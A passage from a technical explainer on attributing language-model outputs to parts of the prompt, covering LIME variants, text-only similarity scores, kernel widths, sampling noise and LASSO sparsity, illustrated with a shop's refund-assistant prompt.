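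- **BARTScore** is the average log-probability that a helper model would write the original answer after reading the new one. It has the same form as the log-probability score, but the probabilities describe the helper and not the model being explained.
- **SUMM** works much like BARTScore, with a summarisation model as the helper. It comes from the explanation library SHAP.
- **Entailment** uses a model trained to judge whether one text implies another, and takes the log-odds of its verdict. Monteiro Paes and colleagues checked both directions and combined them.

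For the shop, the original refusal implies that the purchase is too old for a refund, but this vaguer answer does not imply a 30-day limit. A score that checked only whether the original implies the new answer would not detect that the limit was lost, so checking both directions matters.

To compare the scores, they used each one to explain the same outputs with C-LIME, their low-budget version of LIME, and measured how similarly the resulting weights ranked the parts of the input. They used DistilBART, a small summarisation model, on 1,000 news articles from the XSUM dataset, and Flan-T5-Large, a question-answering model, on 1,000 examples from the SQuAD dataset. The table gives the rank correlation between each score's weights and those from the log-probability score, where 1 is an identical ranking and 0 is no relationship.

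| Text-only score | Summaries (XSUM) | Answers (SQuAD) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| BERTScore | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| BARTScore | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| SUMM | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Entailment | 0.55 | 0.37 |

The text-only scores agreed with one another much more than with log-probability. On the summaries, the correlation was 0.91 between embedding similarity and BERTScore, and 0.95 between BARTScore and SUMM. The second figure is high partly because both scores used the same helper model.

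The low correlations on SQuAD overstate how much the scores differ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also calculated the cosine similarity between sets of weights, which depends mostly on the largest weights. The weights from the text-only scores had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.86 with those from log-probability. The scores therefore seem to give fairly similar weights to the strongest parts of the input but rank the rest differently. In a map of the shop's prompt, the sentence worth 0.40 would probably keep a high weight under a different score, but the ranking of the weaker sentences might change.

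In their deletion tests, an explanation usually did best when the test used the same score as the explanation to measure changes in the output. Log-probability did well whichever score the test used, so they recommend it when it is available. Of the alternatives, they found that BERTScore came closest to it.

In the survey of 88 practitioners, 57% thought the BERTScore maps explained the model better, and 35% thought the log-probability maps did. The participants saw only a text, a summary and coloured maps, so they could judge which explanation seemed convincing but could not see which words had changed the model's output.

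Because these models gave repeatable answers, the comparison favours the text-only scores, which would be noisier for a model that varies its answers.

### LIME with and without log-probabilities

Rezaee and colleagues ran the same sentence-level LIME with both kinds of access. In their WikiBio test, the prompt lists facts about a person, one per sentence, and the model must write a short biography using only those facts. LIME then explains one sentence of the biography. The prompts averaged about 15 sentences, and each explanation used up to 1,000 perturbations and a LASSO regression.

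The version with log-probabilities scored each perturbation by the log-probability of the chosen sentence. The text-only version had the model write a new biography and compared it with that sentence using BERTScore. This puts the text-only version at a disadvantage, because it compares a whole paragraph with one sentence. The extra sentences lower the score even if the chosen sentence reappears word for word, and deleting unrelated facts may raise the score by making the biography shorter.

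Rezaee and colleagues measured faithfulness with two further prompts. One contains only the prompt sentences that LIME selected, and the other contains everything except those sentences. They measured how much of the chosen output sentence survives in each case and subtracted:

gap = survival with only the selected sentences − survival without them

They call the first quantity sufficiency and the second comprehensiveness. A good explanation should have high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness, so the gap between them should be large. In their main version, an entailment model measures survival as the degree to which the new biography entails the chosen sentence.

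With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 0.149 with log-probabilities and 0.131 without them. For the text-only version, sufficiency was 0.659 and comprehensiveness 0.529. The model could often reproduce the sentence without the selected facts, perhaps from what it had learned in training.

The difference of 0.018 is small, about 1.4 times the combined standard deviation of the two gaps (0.007 and 0.011 over three random seeds). The test also used around 67 perturbations per sentence, enough to average out much of the noise in the text. A user who can afford only 100 queries might lose considerably more without log-probabilities.

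Another limitation is that the gap depends on how many sentences a method selects. A method that selected every sentence would leave the full prompt in one test and no facts in the other, which should give a large gap without explaining anything. Rezaee and colleagues kept every sentence with a positive weight, so the methods could select different numbers of sentences.

### Why verbatim overlap can win

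Rezaee and colleagues also measured survival by likelihood and by embedding similarity, and the ranking of the methods changed. The table gives the gaps for Llama 3.1 8B. String matching selects the facts that share names, dates or other words with the chosen output sentence, and never queries the model. ESCI, their own method, is a small network that learns from 20,000 of the model's answers and then explains new prompts without further queries.

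| Measure of survival | String matching | Text-only LIME | ESCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.725 | 0.421 | 0.124 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.240 | 0.301 | 0.023 |
| Entailment | 0.060 | 0.131 | 0.108 |

String matching scores by far the highest on likelihood and the lowest on entailment. If a prompt keeps the facts that share words with a sentence, the model can easily produce those words again. This raises likelihood and embedding scores even if the new text means something else.

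One of their examples shows how that can happen. The prompt gave a baseball player's year of birth as 1969, but the model wrote 1968. If a new biography written from the same fact gave the correct year, it would share nearly every word with the original sentence, so the two embeddings would be similar. But an entailment model should give the new biography a low score, because the two years contradict each other.

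Some of string matching's lead over likelihood may still be deserved. When a task consists of restating facts, the sentence that contains a date is usually the reason the date appears in the output. Entailment models also have flaws. Rezaee and colleagues ignored the "neutral" verdict and compared only entailment with contradiction, so an answer that neither implies nor contradicts the original, like the shop's sale-item refusal, would get a score that depends on two weak signals.

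The same model or formula should not both produce an explanation and judge it. Rezaee and colleagues avoided embedding similarity as LIME's score for this reason. Their substitute, BERTScore, is also built from embedding similarities, so LIME's first place on that measure may be partly circular. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared C-LIME with the model's own ranking of the important parts, using Granite-3.3 on XSUM. C-LIME scored about twice as high (18.9 against 9.5) when log-probability both produced the explanation and judged it. When BARTScore filled both roles, the gap was smaller (15.4 against 12.4).

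### Why the same prompt gives different answers

When a language model picks its next token at random, a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely one. The model gives each token a raw score z, and the token's probability at temperature T is proportional to exp(z/T). If two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30% at a temperature of 1, they have 84% and 16% at 0.5, and 60% and 40% at 2. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token.

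A temperature of zero removes most of the variation but not always all of it. Computers round their results, so a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. That order can change with the number of other customers' requests the provider processes at the same time. The difference is tiny, but it can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and a different token early on can change the rest of the answer. The provider may also update its hardware or software between queries.

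Users of the newest models have little control over this. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept a temperature setting, because OpenAI's rule for log-probabilities also covers temperature. OpenAI has deprecated the seed, a number meant to make repeated requests return the same result, and its documentation warns that "determinism is not guaranteed". Newer models also reject the setting for requesting several answers at once, so each repeat needs a separate request containing the whole prompt.

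The shop can measure the noise by sending the unaltered prompt 20 times and scoring each answer. It can also use one of these fresh answers to score LIME's first sample, which is the unaltered prompt. Comparing the original answer with itself would give that sample a score of 1, which no fresh answer would match. The original answer is one random draw, and fresh answers to the same prompt may have an average similarity to it of only 0.8. Because the first sample has the largest closeness weight, a score of 1 would tend to make the regression overstate the effect of removing sentences.

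### Testing whether a change exceeds chance

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, argue that one answer before a change and one answer after it are not enough, because the two could differ by chance. Their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, compares sets of answers:

1. Draw several answers to the original prompt.
2. Replace one token with another that has a similar embedding, and draw several answers to the new prompt.
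3. Measure the similarity of every pair of answers to the original prompt. This shows how much answers vary when nothing changes.
4. Measure the similarity of every answer to the original prompt with every answer to the new one.
5. Compare the two sets of similarities to get an effect size and a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the change had no effect.

Their effect size is the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between answers from different groups, minus the average distance between answers within each group. Suppose the shop's answers differ by 0.20 on average under the full prompt, by 0.22 without the refund rule, and by 0.35 between the two prompts. The energy distance is then 2 × 0.35 − 0.20 − 0.22 = 0.28. If the average distance between the two prompts' answers were 0.21, the energy distance would be zero, and removing the rule would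 have had no visible effect beyond the usual variation.

The method needs only text and an embedding model, and it can detect a change in the spread of the answers as well as in their average. Rauba and colleagues illustrate it with requests for legal advice. In one, the answers changed with the person's name, which should not have mattered. They also test their settings but do not benchmark the method against others, because they regard the task as new.

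Ten answers per prompt give 100 pairs between the two groups, but the pairs are not independent, because each answer appears in ten of them. A safe way to get a p-value is to shuffle whole answers between the groups many times and count how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one. Rauba and colleagues average p-values over several replacement tokens, but an average of p-values is not always a valid p-value. False alarms also become more likely with more tests. If the shop tests 20 irrelevant sentences separately at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%.

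Replacing a token with a similar one also measures something different from deleting it. Changing "30 days" to "31 days" might leave every answer the same, even though the assistant relies on the rule. For the shop, deleting a sentence and comparing sets of answers would be more useful. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a test of this kind for any change to the prompt. It assumes that answers people consider equally similar also have equally similar embeddings. The answer that reverses the shop's decision would probably violate that assumption.

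Both methods test one change at a time, so they do not separate the effects of many sentences as LIME does.

### gSMILE: a regression on distances

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) builds the distance between outputs into a LIME-style regression. The distance used is Word Mover's Distance, the smallest total movement that turns the word embeddings of one text into those of another. It is a form of the Wasserstein distance, which compares two distributions.

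gSMILE removes or replaces words in the prompt and collects the new outputs. It then measures two distances for each perturbation. The distance between the original and altered prompts determines the closeness weight, and the distance between the original and new outputs is the score. A weighted linear regression gives each word its weight. Since the score measures distance from the original output, keeping an influential word lowers it, and the word's weight is negative.

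Unlike in the original LIME package, removing a greeting should count as a smaller change than removing a policy clause, because the closeness weight depends on meaning. One weakness of the score for the shop is that it shows that an answer changed but not in which direction, so a switch to approval could get the same value as a refusal for a new reason.

Dehghani and colleagues define the score as a distance between distributions of possible outputs, but their procedure describes only one output per prompt. Their significance test pools the embeddings from two outputs, splits them at random 100,000 times, and counts how often the random groups are further apart than the real ones. With one output per prompt, the pool can contain only parts of two texts, such as their words. The test can then show that the texts use different words, but not that they differ more than two answers to the same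 prompt usually do. Generating several answers per prompt would fix this but cost several times as much.

gSMILE also excludes perturbations whose effect is not significant. This can distort the regression, because an answer that hardly changes is evidence that the removed words did not matter. Discarding these small changes can make the remaining weights too large. The gSMILE paper tested the method on GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1 and Llama 3.1, which are now old models.

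### Scores that rarely change

Noise in the score makes the weights unreliable. A score that never changes is also a problem, because it can make every weight zero. Suppose the shop scores each answer as 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, and every perturbation in the sample leads to a refusal. The regression can fit the data perfectly with a baseline of 1 and a weight of zero for every sentence. Any penalty on the weights is also zero, so no other solution is better.

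The prompt may strongly influence the answer even when the map is blank. Suppose any one of six sentences in a 20-sentence prompt is enough to make the assistant refuse a refund, so it approves the refund only if all six are removed. If each sentence has a 50% chance of removal, the assistant approves the refund in one perturbation out of 64 on average. With 50 perturbations, there is a 45% chance that none produces an approval and the map is blank. With 300, the chance is below 1%.

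A single approval does not solve the problem, because the mask that produced it might remove ten sentences, including the six that matter. The regression cannot isolate those six from one answer.

A finer score of the text helps only if the text changes. At a temperature of zero, the assistant may return the same refusal for most perturbations, and BERTScore, embeddings and entailment then all give the same value for each of them. Suppose removing the refund rule lowers the probability of a refusal from 0.999 to 0.95. A model that always picks the most likely answer refuses in both cases, but the log-odds fall from 6.9 to 2.9, so a log-probability score would show a large effect.

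Random sampling can recover some of this information, since about one answer in 20 would then be an approval. But the shop would need about 80 answers to each of the two prompts for the expected difference in refusal rates to be twice its standard error. Before treating a blank map as evidence that no sentence matters, the shop should count how many perturbations changed the score. If none did, it can't tell from the map which sentences the assistant relied on.

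## How wide a neighbourhood to sample

How often the score changes depends partly on how much text each mask removes. If any one of six sentences is enough for a refusal, only a mask that removes all six produces an approval. Removing each sentence with 50% probability does this in one perturbation out of 64, and removing at most three sentences never does. The original LIME package would do it in 15% of perturbations, because its masks often remove nearly all the text.

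Two settings control how wide the neighbourhood is. The sampler sets how many features each mask removes, and therefore which prompts the shop pays for. Once the shop has paid for the answers, the kernel sets how much each one counts in the regression.

Samplers differ widely in how much text they remove. The package removes an average of 10.5 of the shop's 20 sentences, but the number varies from 1 to 20. With Interpreto's default of 50% removal, 96% of masks remove between 6 and 14 sentences, and only one in 5,000 removes two or fewer. MExGen stays much closer to the original by removing at most two or three units at a time.

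### Working out the kernel by hand

The text package measures the distance between a mask and the full prompt as D = 100 × (1 − √q), where q is the share of features that the mask keeps. The square root comes from the cosine between a list of d ones and a list with qd ones. The closeness weight is then

π = exp(−D² / 2h²)

where h is the kernel width. For a prompt that keeps half of its features, √0.5 is 0.707, so D is 29.3 and D² is about 858. At the default width of 25, 2h² is 1,250, and the weight is exp(−0.69), or 0.50. At a width of 5, 2h² is only 50, and the weight falls to exp(−17.2), or 0.00000004.

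| Kernel width | Weight when 90% is kept | 50% kept | 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.00000004 | Practically 0 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.014 | Practically 0 |
| 25 (default) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 100 | Nearly 1 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

These weights depend only on the share of features removed, so they are the same whether the prompt is split into 20 sentences or 400 words. With Euclidean distance between masks, the distance is the square root of the number of features removed, so removing the same share of a longer prompt gives a larger distance. DEEL, a research programme with its own version of LIME, warns users to adapt the width to the size of the input, because otherwise all the similarities will be close to zero. Copying a width from one library to another can therefore produce very different weights.

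### Effective sample size

A perturbation with almost no weight costs as much as any other but adds little to the regression. In *Green LIME*, Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) raise this objection to LIME on numerical tables, where many of the sampled points lie too far from the original to matter. They propose choosing the points with optimal experimental design, a set of statistical methods for getting the most information from a limited number of observations.

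The effective sample size measures this waste. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights:

(Σᵢ πᵢ)² / Σᵢ πᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the perturbation count when all the weights are equal. If one perturbation has a weight of 1 and nine others have weights of 0.01, it is about 1.2, so the shop has paid for ten answers and received little more than one answer's worth of data.

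The table shows the effective sample size for 1,000 perturbations of the shop's prompt under two samplers.

| Kernel width | Package's sampler | Each sentence removed with 50% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 150 | About 10 |
| 25 | About 640 | About 890 |

At a width of 5, removing each sentence independently with 50% probability works very badly, because hardly any of the resulting masks are close enough to the original to get meaningful weight. The package's sampler does better because it includes some masks that remove only one or two sentences. The effective sample size depends only on the masks and the width, so the shop can calculate it before sending any queries.

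The loss of precision is even larger than these figures suggest. With 1,000 perturbations from the package's sampler and no penalty, the standard error of a sentence's weight (the typical size of its random error) would be about 0.017 at a width of 25. At a width of 5 it would be about 0.05, nearly as large as the effect of the instruction worth 0.06. Matching the precision of the wider kernel would take more than eight times as many queries, although the effective sample size is only about four times smaller. The rest of the difference arises because nearby prompts have few sentences missing, so the regression has little data on the score when a given sentence is absent.

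### How a fixed penalty can empty the map

Small closeness weights cause another problem when the regression has a penalty on its coefficients, which are the feature weights in the explanation. Shrinking every closeness weight reduces the weighted squared error but does not change the penalty. Once the weights are small enough, keeping all the coefficients close to zero minimises the sum of the two, however badly the surrogate then predicts the scores.

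With 1,000 perturbations at a width of 25, the package's penalty of 1 shrinks the shop's coefficients by only about 1%. With 100 perturbations at a width of 5, it would cut the refund rule's coefficient from 0.40 to less than 0.20 on average. If the shop hides small coefficients, the map could then look nearly empty, although the sentences matter as much as before. The problem wouldn't be visible in the package's own display, which scales its colours to the largest coefficient. Refitting the same answers without the penalty, or with a much smaller one, shows how much of the shrinkage came from the penalty.

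Tan and colleagues traced LIME's instability on images to this mechanism. They used a kernel width of 0.25 with Euclidean distance. For an image divided into 20 segments, this gives a mask that removes one segment a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and one that removes ten a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. LIME's image sampler removes each segment with 50% probability, so only about one mask in 50,000 removes fewer than two segments. A run with 1,000 perturbations would usually contain no such mask apart from the original image, and the penalty would dominate. At widths of 0.25 and 0.5, LIME's surrogate explained almost none of the variation in the classifier's output.

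Their setting is harsher than the default in the LIME package, whose documentation lists cosine distance for images as well as text. With unscaled cosine distance and a width of 0.25, a mask that removes half of the segments has a weight of 0.50, the same as in the text package. Euclidean distance is still a legitimate choice. According to *Chapter 13 LIME and Neighborhood* by SLDS-LMU, a statistics group in Munich, Ribeiro and colleagues recommend it for images and cosine distance for text.

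### GLIME: sampling nearby prompts directly

Tan and colleagues solve this by moving the kernel into the sampler. GLIME draws nearby masks more often and gives every answer the same weight, rather than drawing masks from a wide range and discounting the distant ones. It draws each mask with probability proportional to the mask's original probability multiplied by its closeness weight. As the perturbation count grows, both versions approach the same explanation, but GLIME does not use queries on prompts that would get almost no weight.

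For the text package's kernel at a width of 5, this means removing one of the shop's sentences in 46% of perturbations, two in 31%, three in 16%, and more in the rest. With 1,000 perturbations, the standard error of a sentence's weight would fall from 0.05 to about 0.022. But the shop must choose the width before it pays. With the package's sampler, it can refit the same answers at any width for free, whereas answers drawn only from nearby prompts provide little information about a wider neighbourhood.

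In the experiments, Tan and colleagues explained a classifier's labels for 100 photographs with ten random seeds each. They measured stability as the overlap between the 20 strongest segments in different runs, using the Jaccard index. At a width of 0.25, LIME reached only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 perturbations. LIME became more stable as the width grew, while the version of GLIME that uses LIME's masks showed the opposite pattern:

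| Width | Chance that GLIME removes a given segment | Stability, 128 perturbations | Stability, 1,024 perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00001% | 0.952 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.596 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.533 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 49% | 0.493 | 0.661 |

The removal probabilities follow from GLIME's formula, and they make the first row doubtful. If the experiment used that formula, a run with 1,024 perturbations of a 50-segment image would almost always consist of 1,024 unaltered copies. The regression would then have no way to distinguish the segments, and if the software broke the tie the same way each time, the results would look almost perfectly stable. The other rows are more informative, and in those rows runs still disagreed considerably even with 1,024 perturbations.

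Tan and colleagues also compared LIME and GLIME on 100 film reviews with a text classifier, and GLIME was again more stable. None of these results includes noise in the model's answers.

### The same prompt at different widths

If the sentences interact, the width also affects what the explanation describes, because the weights depend on it. If their effects simply add up, as in the shop's original example, every width leads to the same weights once there is enough data, and only the noise and the shrinkage differ.

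The prompt with two copies of the refund rule, either of which is enough for a refusal, shows how. Suppose the prompt has 18 other sentences that do not matter, the scores have no noise, and the regression has no penalty. With the package's sampler and plenty of perturbations, each copy gets these weights:

| Kernel width | Weight of each copy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 0.35 |
| No kernel | 0.50 |

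Deleting one copy of the refund rule doesn't change the decision, and the narrow kernel correctly gives each copy a weight close to zero. This makes the rule look unimportant, although the decision would be reversed if the shop deleted both copies. The wide kernel shows that the rule matters but exaggerates the effect of deleting a single copy.

A weight can even change sign as the kernel widens. The instruction to keep to the written policy makes a refusal more likely while the 30-day rule is in the prompt. Without the rule, it might make an approval more likely, because the remaining policy gives no reason to refuse. A narrow kernel mostly compares prompts that still contain the rule, while a wide one includes many that do not. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, found a real case in which the word "came" had a negative weight at a width of about 10 and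 a positive one above 20. They know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default of 25 unsatisfactory in many respects.

Their mathematical analysis is more favourable to LIME on simple models. In one test, the model returned 1 if a restaurant review contained "food", or both "about" and "everything". Over 100 runs with the default settings, LIME gave these three words high weights and the others almost none, as the theory predicted. "Food", which was enough on its own, had the largest weight. Each run used 5,000 perturbations of a review with only 35 different words, or more than 140 perturbations per feature.

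The theory also gives a perturbation count that guarantees weights close to their long-run values, but it is too large to be useful for planning a budget. It grows with the ninth power of the number of features and includes a factor of about 10⁶⁹ at the default width. Tan and colleagues' guaranteed count for GLIME is much smaller but still includes a factor of about 10²⁷ at a width of 0.25. Both counts would certainly be enough, but the experiments needed far fewer perturbations.

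### OptiLIME: choosing a width by its fit

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, treat the neighbourhood's width as a trade-off between fit and stability. They ran LIME at many widths on a curve with one input variable. As the width grew, LIME's straight line matched the curve less well, but its slope varied less between runs. A short stretch of a curve is nearly straight, but points that are close together leave the slope poorly determined.

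OptiLIME lets the user set a minimum fit, such as an R² of 0.9, and looks for the largest width that achieves it. This should give the most stable explanation that meets the minimum. In a medical example with data on 14,407 people, the best width differed between two patients, so a width tuned on one prompt may not suit the next.

The example search evaluated 60 widths. If each evaluation used 1,000 new perturbations, a customer of a paid API would have to pay for 60,000 queries. The customer could avoid almost all of this cost by reusing the model's answers to one set of perturbations, because the width affects only the regression fitted to those answers.

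Noise in the model's answers is harder to avoid. Visani and colleagues assume there is none, so they regard the ridge penalty as unnecessary and, at small widths, harmful. In the shop's example, a surrogate with the right weights would account for about 53% of the variation in the scores at a width of 25 and only 28% at a width of 5, and it would not reach 90% at any width. The fit gets worse as the neighbourhood shrinks, the reverse of OptiLIME's pattern, because nearby prompts differ less in their true scores while the noise stays the same.

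A small budget could still appear to reach it. With 100 perturbations from the package's sampler, a width of 5 leaves an effective sample size of about 15, fewer than the surrogate's 21 adjustable numbers, so the reported fit could be excellent. ELI5's developers similarly warn that a score can be high because the similarity measure leaves an area too small to be interesting. The shop should therefore compare widths by their fit on answers that it kept out of the regression.

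### LINEX: small budgets on short texts

*Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) varies both the neighbourhood width and the perturbation count. Its method, LINEX, resamples the perturbations to create two or more overlapping datasets and looks for weights that suit all of them. With two datasets, a feature gets the smaller of its two weights if they have the same sign, and zero if they don't. LINEX needs no more queries than LIME because it reuses the model's answers.

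The LINEX experiments used between 25 and 100 perturbations on single sentences from film reviews. The smallest width caused numerical problems when the perturbations removed words at random, as one would expect if nearly all the weights were close to zero. Across the datasets, LINEX's explanations generally became more stable with more perturbations, or stayed about the same. Stability here means that similar inputs get similar explanations, not that LIME produces the same map when run twice on one prompt. Each result is also an average over all the widths, so it does not show whether narrow kernels need more perturbations.

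For random word removal on the reviews, Dhurandhar and colleagues report only the average error of the surrogate's predictions relative to the classifier's. It was 0.069 for LINEX and 0.079 for LIME, with standard errors above 0.03, so the difference could easily be chance. LINEX would also need care with a noisy model, because it sets a feature's weight to zero when the weight has opposite signs in two datasets, whether the feature's effect really varies or the answers are noisy.

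### What a wide neighbourhood costs

A wide neighbourhood includes prompts that no longer make sense. If the customer's message is three sentences long, the package's sampler removes all three in about 26% of perturbations. The assistant then has no request to refuse and might ask how it can help, which lowers the score for reasons unrelated to the refund policy. A kernel width of 25 reduces these prompts to about 6% of the total weight. Keeping the customer's message fixed would avoid the problem, but the message would then get no weight in the explanation.

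Even when the model handles missing text well, a wide neighbourhood averages its behaviour over conditions far from the original prompt. For example, in Mardaoui and Garreau's analysis of simple linear classifiers, LIME's weight for a word was about 1.36 times the word's contribution in the original text. This happened because the classifiers scale word counts to a fixed total length, so deleting some words makes the remaining ones count for more. LIME overstated all the words by about the same factor, so their ranking stayed the same, but a language model's reaction to missing text is unlikely to be so uniform.

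### Giving every mask the same weight

Despite these drawbacks, some methods drop the kernel and draw all masks with equal probability, which amounts to removing each feature with 50% probability. Every paid answer then counts fully in the fit, and there is no width to choose. Removing each feature about half the time also gives the most precise comparison of scores with and without it when the features' effects add up. The weights are easy to interpret because, with enough data, each equals the average score with the feature minus the average score without it, even if the features interact. In Tan and colleagues' image experiments, removing the kernel made LIME more stable at widths of 0.25 and 0.5 and made little difference at 1 and 5.

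A user can also stay near the original prompt without the kernel by lowering the chance of removal. The table shows what this would mean for the shop with 1,000 perturbations, no penalty and additive effects.

| Chance of removing each sentence | Average number removed | Standard error of each weight | Prompts missing the whole three-sentence message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.013 | 12.5% |
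| 20% | 4 | 0.016 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 2 | 0.021 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 1 | 0.029 | 0.01% |

Lowering the removal rate from 50% to 20% almost eliminates the prompts without a customer message and makes the weights only slightly less precise. For a prompt like the shop's, 20% is therefore a better starting point than 50% removal or a narrow kernel.

It would fail if the assistant had many separate reasons to refuse. If six sentences were each enough to cause a refusal, only about one perturbation in 15,600 would omit all six, so a run of 1,000 would almost certainly produce a blank map. The shop could then send a few dozen prompts with half of their sentences missing. If some of those lead to an approval, the blank map came from too narrow a neighbourhood.

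## Why few perturbations can give a sparse map

A small perturbation count can also produce a short or blank map. LIME may highlight two or three sentences when run with 50 perturbations instead of 5,000, but whether the smaller sample makes the explanation sparser depends on the regression method. With LASSO it does, provided the penalty rises as the count falls. With least squares, a small sample puts large weights on irrelevant features. With ridge regression and a fixed display length, the list is the same length at any count.

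The calculations below assume that the shop removes each sentence with 50% probability and gives every perturbation the same closeness weight.

### Least squares and ridge regression

Least squares has no penalty, so almost every feature gets a nonzero weight. With 25 perturbations of the shop's prompt, least squares must fit 21 numbers to 25 noisy scores, and a typical weight would be wrong by about 0.2. The largest weight among the 17 irrelevant sentences would often be around 0.4, as large as the true effect of the refund rule.

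With fewer perturbations than features, least squares has no single solution. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, points out that at least one feature will have a positive weight in one solution and a negative weight in another, although both fit the scores equally well. Software commonly returns the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which spreads small weights over nearly all the features.

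With ridge regression, the display setting determines how many features are listed, whether the user pays for 25 perturbations or 5,000. A small budget changes which features are listed. Suppose the shop displays three sentences, which is the right number, and the masks are uncorrelated. The list then contains the right three in about 6% of runs with 25 perturbations, just under 30% with 100, and about 80% with 400.

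Using LASSO to pick a fixed number of features has the same weakness. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction from a random forest trained on breast cancer data. Each run used 1,000 perturbations and selected the top five features. Three features appeared consistently, but the other two kept changing. The forest always gives the same output for the same input, so all of this variation came from LIME's random sampling.

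*The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) reports a simulation in which using few perturbations produced diffuse maps rather than sparse ones. Karakaya and Ercetin divided a photograph of an astronaut into more and more segments while keeping the number of perturbations at 300. The simulated model responded only to the brightness of the face, so the correct map was known. With few segments, the map showed the face clearly. As the number of segments rose from about 150 towards 300, the maps became noisy and diffuse, and their correlation with the correct map fell sharply. Liu and colleagues describe the same problem in long documents and call it attribution dilution. Karakaya and Ercetin call the regression ridge in their text and LASSO in a caption, but one would expect diffuse maps from ridge.

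### How LASSO sets weights to zero

LASSO always has a solution with at most n nonzero weights, where n is the number of perturbations. For a 6,000-word contract and 1,000 perturbations, that solution gives at least 5,000 words a weight of zero, even if every word affects the model's output.

Tibshirani warns that other papers have misquoted this result as applying to every solution. If two features are removed in exactly the same perturbations, LASSO can divide their joint weight between them in any proportion. Masks contain only zeros and ones, so such matches can easily occur. If the shop used its 400 words as features and sent only ten perturbations, about 78 pairs of words would match by chance. Two programs given the same answers could then highlight different words. They would not give the same word opposite signs, because two LASSO solutions never do.

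With 20 sentences and 25 perturbations, the limit of n nonzero weights has no effect, so the penalty alone determines how many sentences keep a nonzero weight. For uncorrelated masks, the threshold for keeping a nonzero weight can be derived in three steps.

1. **Estimate each effect.** Take the average score of the perturbations that keep a sentence and subtract the average score of those that remove it. Each average covers about n/2 scores, so the standard error of the difference is √(2σ²/n + 2σ²/n) = 2σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.
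2. **Apply the penalty.** At the LASSO solution, every feature with a nonzero weight has the same absolute covariance with the surrogate's errors, and the penalty fixes its size. Features with a weight of zero have a covariance no larger than that. With uncorrelated masks, each covariance depends only on the feature's own weight. LASSO therefore moves every estimated effect towards zero by the same amount, t, and sets any effect smaller than t to exactly zero.
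3. **Match the penalty to the noise.** An irrelevant sentence has no true effect, but its estimated effect is rarely zero. The largest of d such estimates is about √(2 ln d) standard errors, so t must be about that large to exclude most irrelevant sentences.

The threshold is therefore

t = 2σ√(2 ln d / n)

For the shop, d is 20 and σ is 0.2, so t is about 0.98/√n. The table shows the weights LASSO would give if each feature's estimated effect equalled its true effect.

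| Perturbations | Threshold | Refund rule (true effect 0.40) | Remark about the parcel (0.15) | Instruction to keep to the policy (0.06) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

One sentence passes the threshold with 25 perturbations, two with 100 and three with 400. The prompt and the model are the same in every row. Halving the threshold takes four times as many perturbations. Increasing the feature count from 20 to 400 raises the threshold by only 41%, although each word would usually have a smaller effect than the sentence that contains it.

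In the Python library scikit-learn, the penalty setting is called alpha. If the masks consist of zeros and ones, alpha should be a quarter of t, or about 0.049 for 25 perturbations and 0.012 for 400.

### Where the approximation is rough

Estimated effects vary around the true ones, so an effect near the threshold appears in the map in only some runs. The remark about the parcel would appear in about 28% of runs with 25 perturbations and 90% with 100. The instruction with an effect of 0.06 would appear in about 17% of runs with 100 perturbations and 71% with 400.

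When a weak effect survives LASSO, its estimate before shrinkage is usually too high. With 25 perturbations, the remark appears only when its estimated effect exceeds 0.20, and the average estimate in those runs is about 0.25. Ribeiro and colleagues' version of LIME refits the chosen features by least squares, which undoes the shrinkage. This improves the refund rule's weight, but it would give the remark a weight of about 0.25 when its true effect is 0.15.

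The masks are also never perfectly uncorrelated. With 25 perturbations, the removal patterns of two sentences typically have a correlation of about 0.2, positive or negative, so part of the refund rule's effect can appear to belong to another sentence. LASSO corrects for this only partly, because it has halved the rule's weight and left the rest of the effect in the errors. That leftover effect raises the effective noise from 0.20 to about 0.24 and the threshold by about a fifth. With 400 perturbations, the increase is negligible.

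The factor √(2 ln d) is slightly cautious for 20 features. It equals 2.4, while the largest of 20 pure-noise estimates is typically about 2.1 standard errors. The chance that at least one of the 17 irrelevant sentences survives is still about 22%. More perturbations do not reduce that chance, because the threshold falls at the same rate as the noise.

### Whether a better method could find the weak sentences

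Karakaya and Ercetin treat the explanation as a message and each query as one use of a noisy channel. Each use can carry only limited information about which features matter. If k of the d features matter, identifying them takes a number of queries proportional to k log(d/k), while estimating all d weights takes a number proportional to d. Sparse explanations can therefore require far fewer queries, at least in theory.

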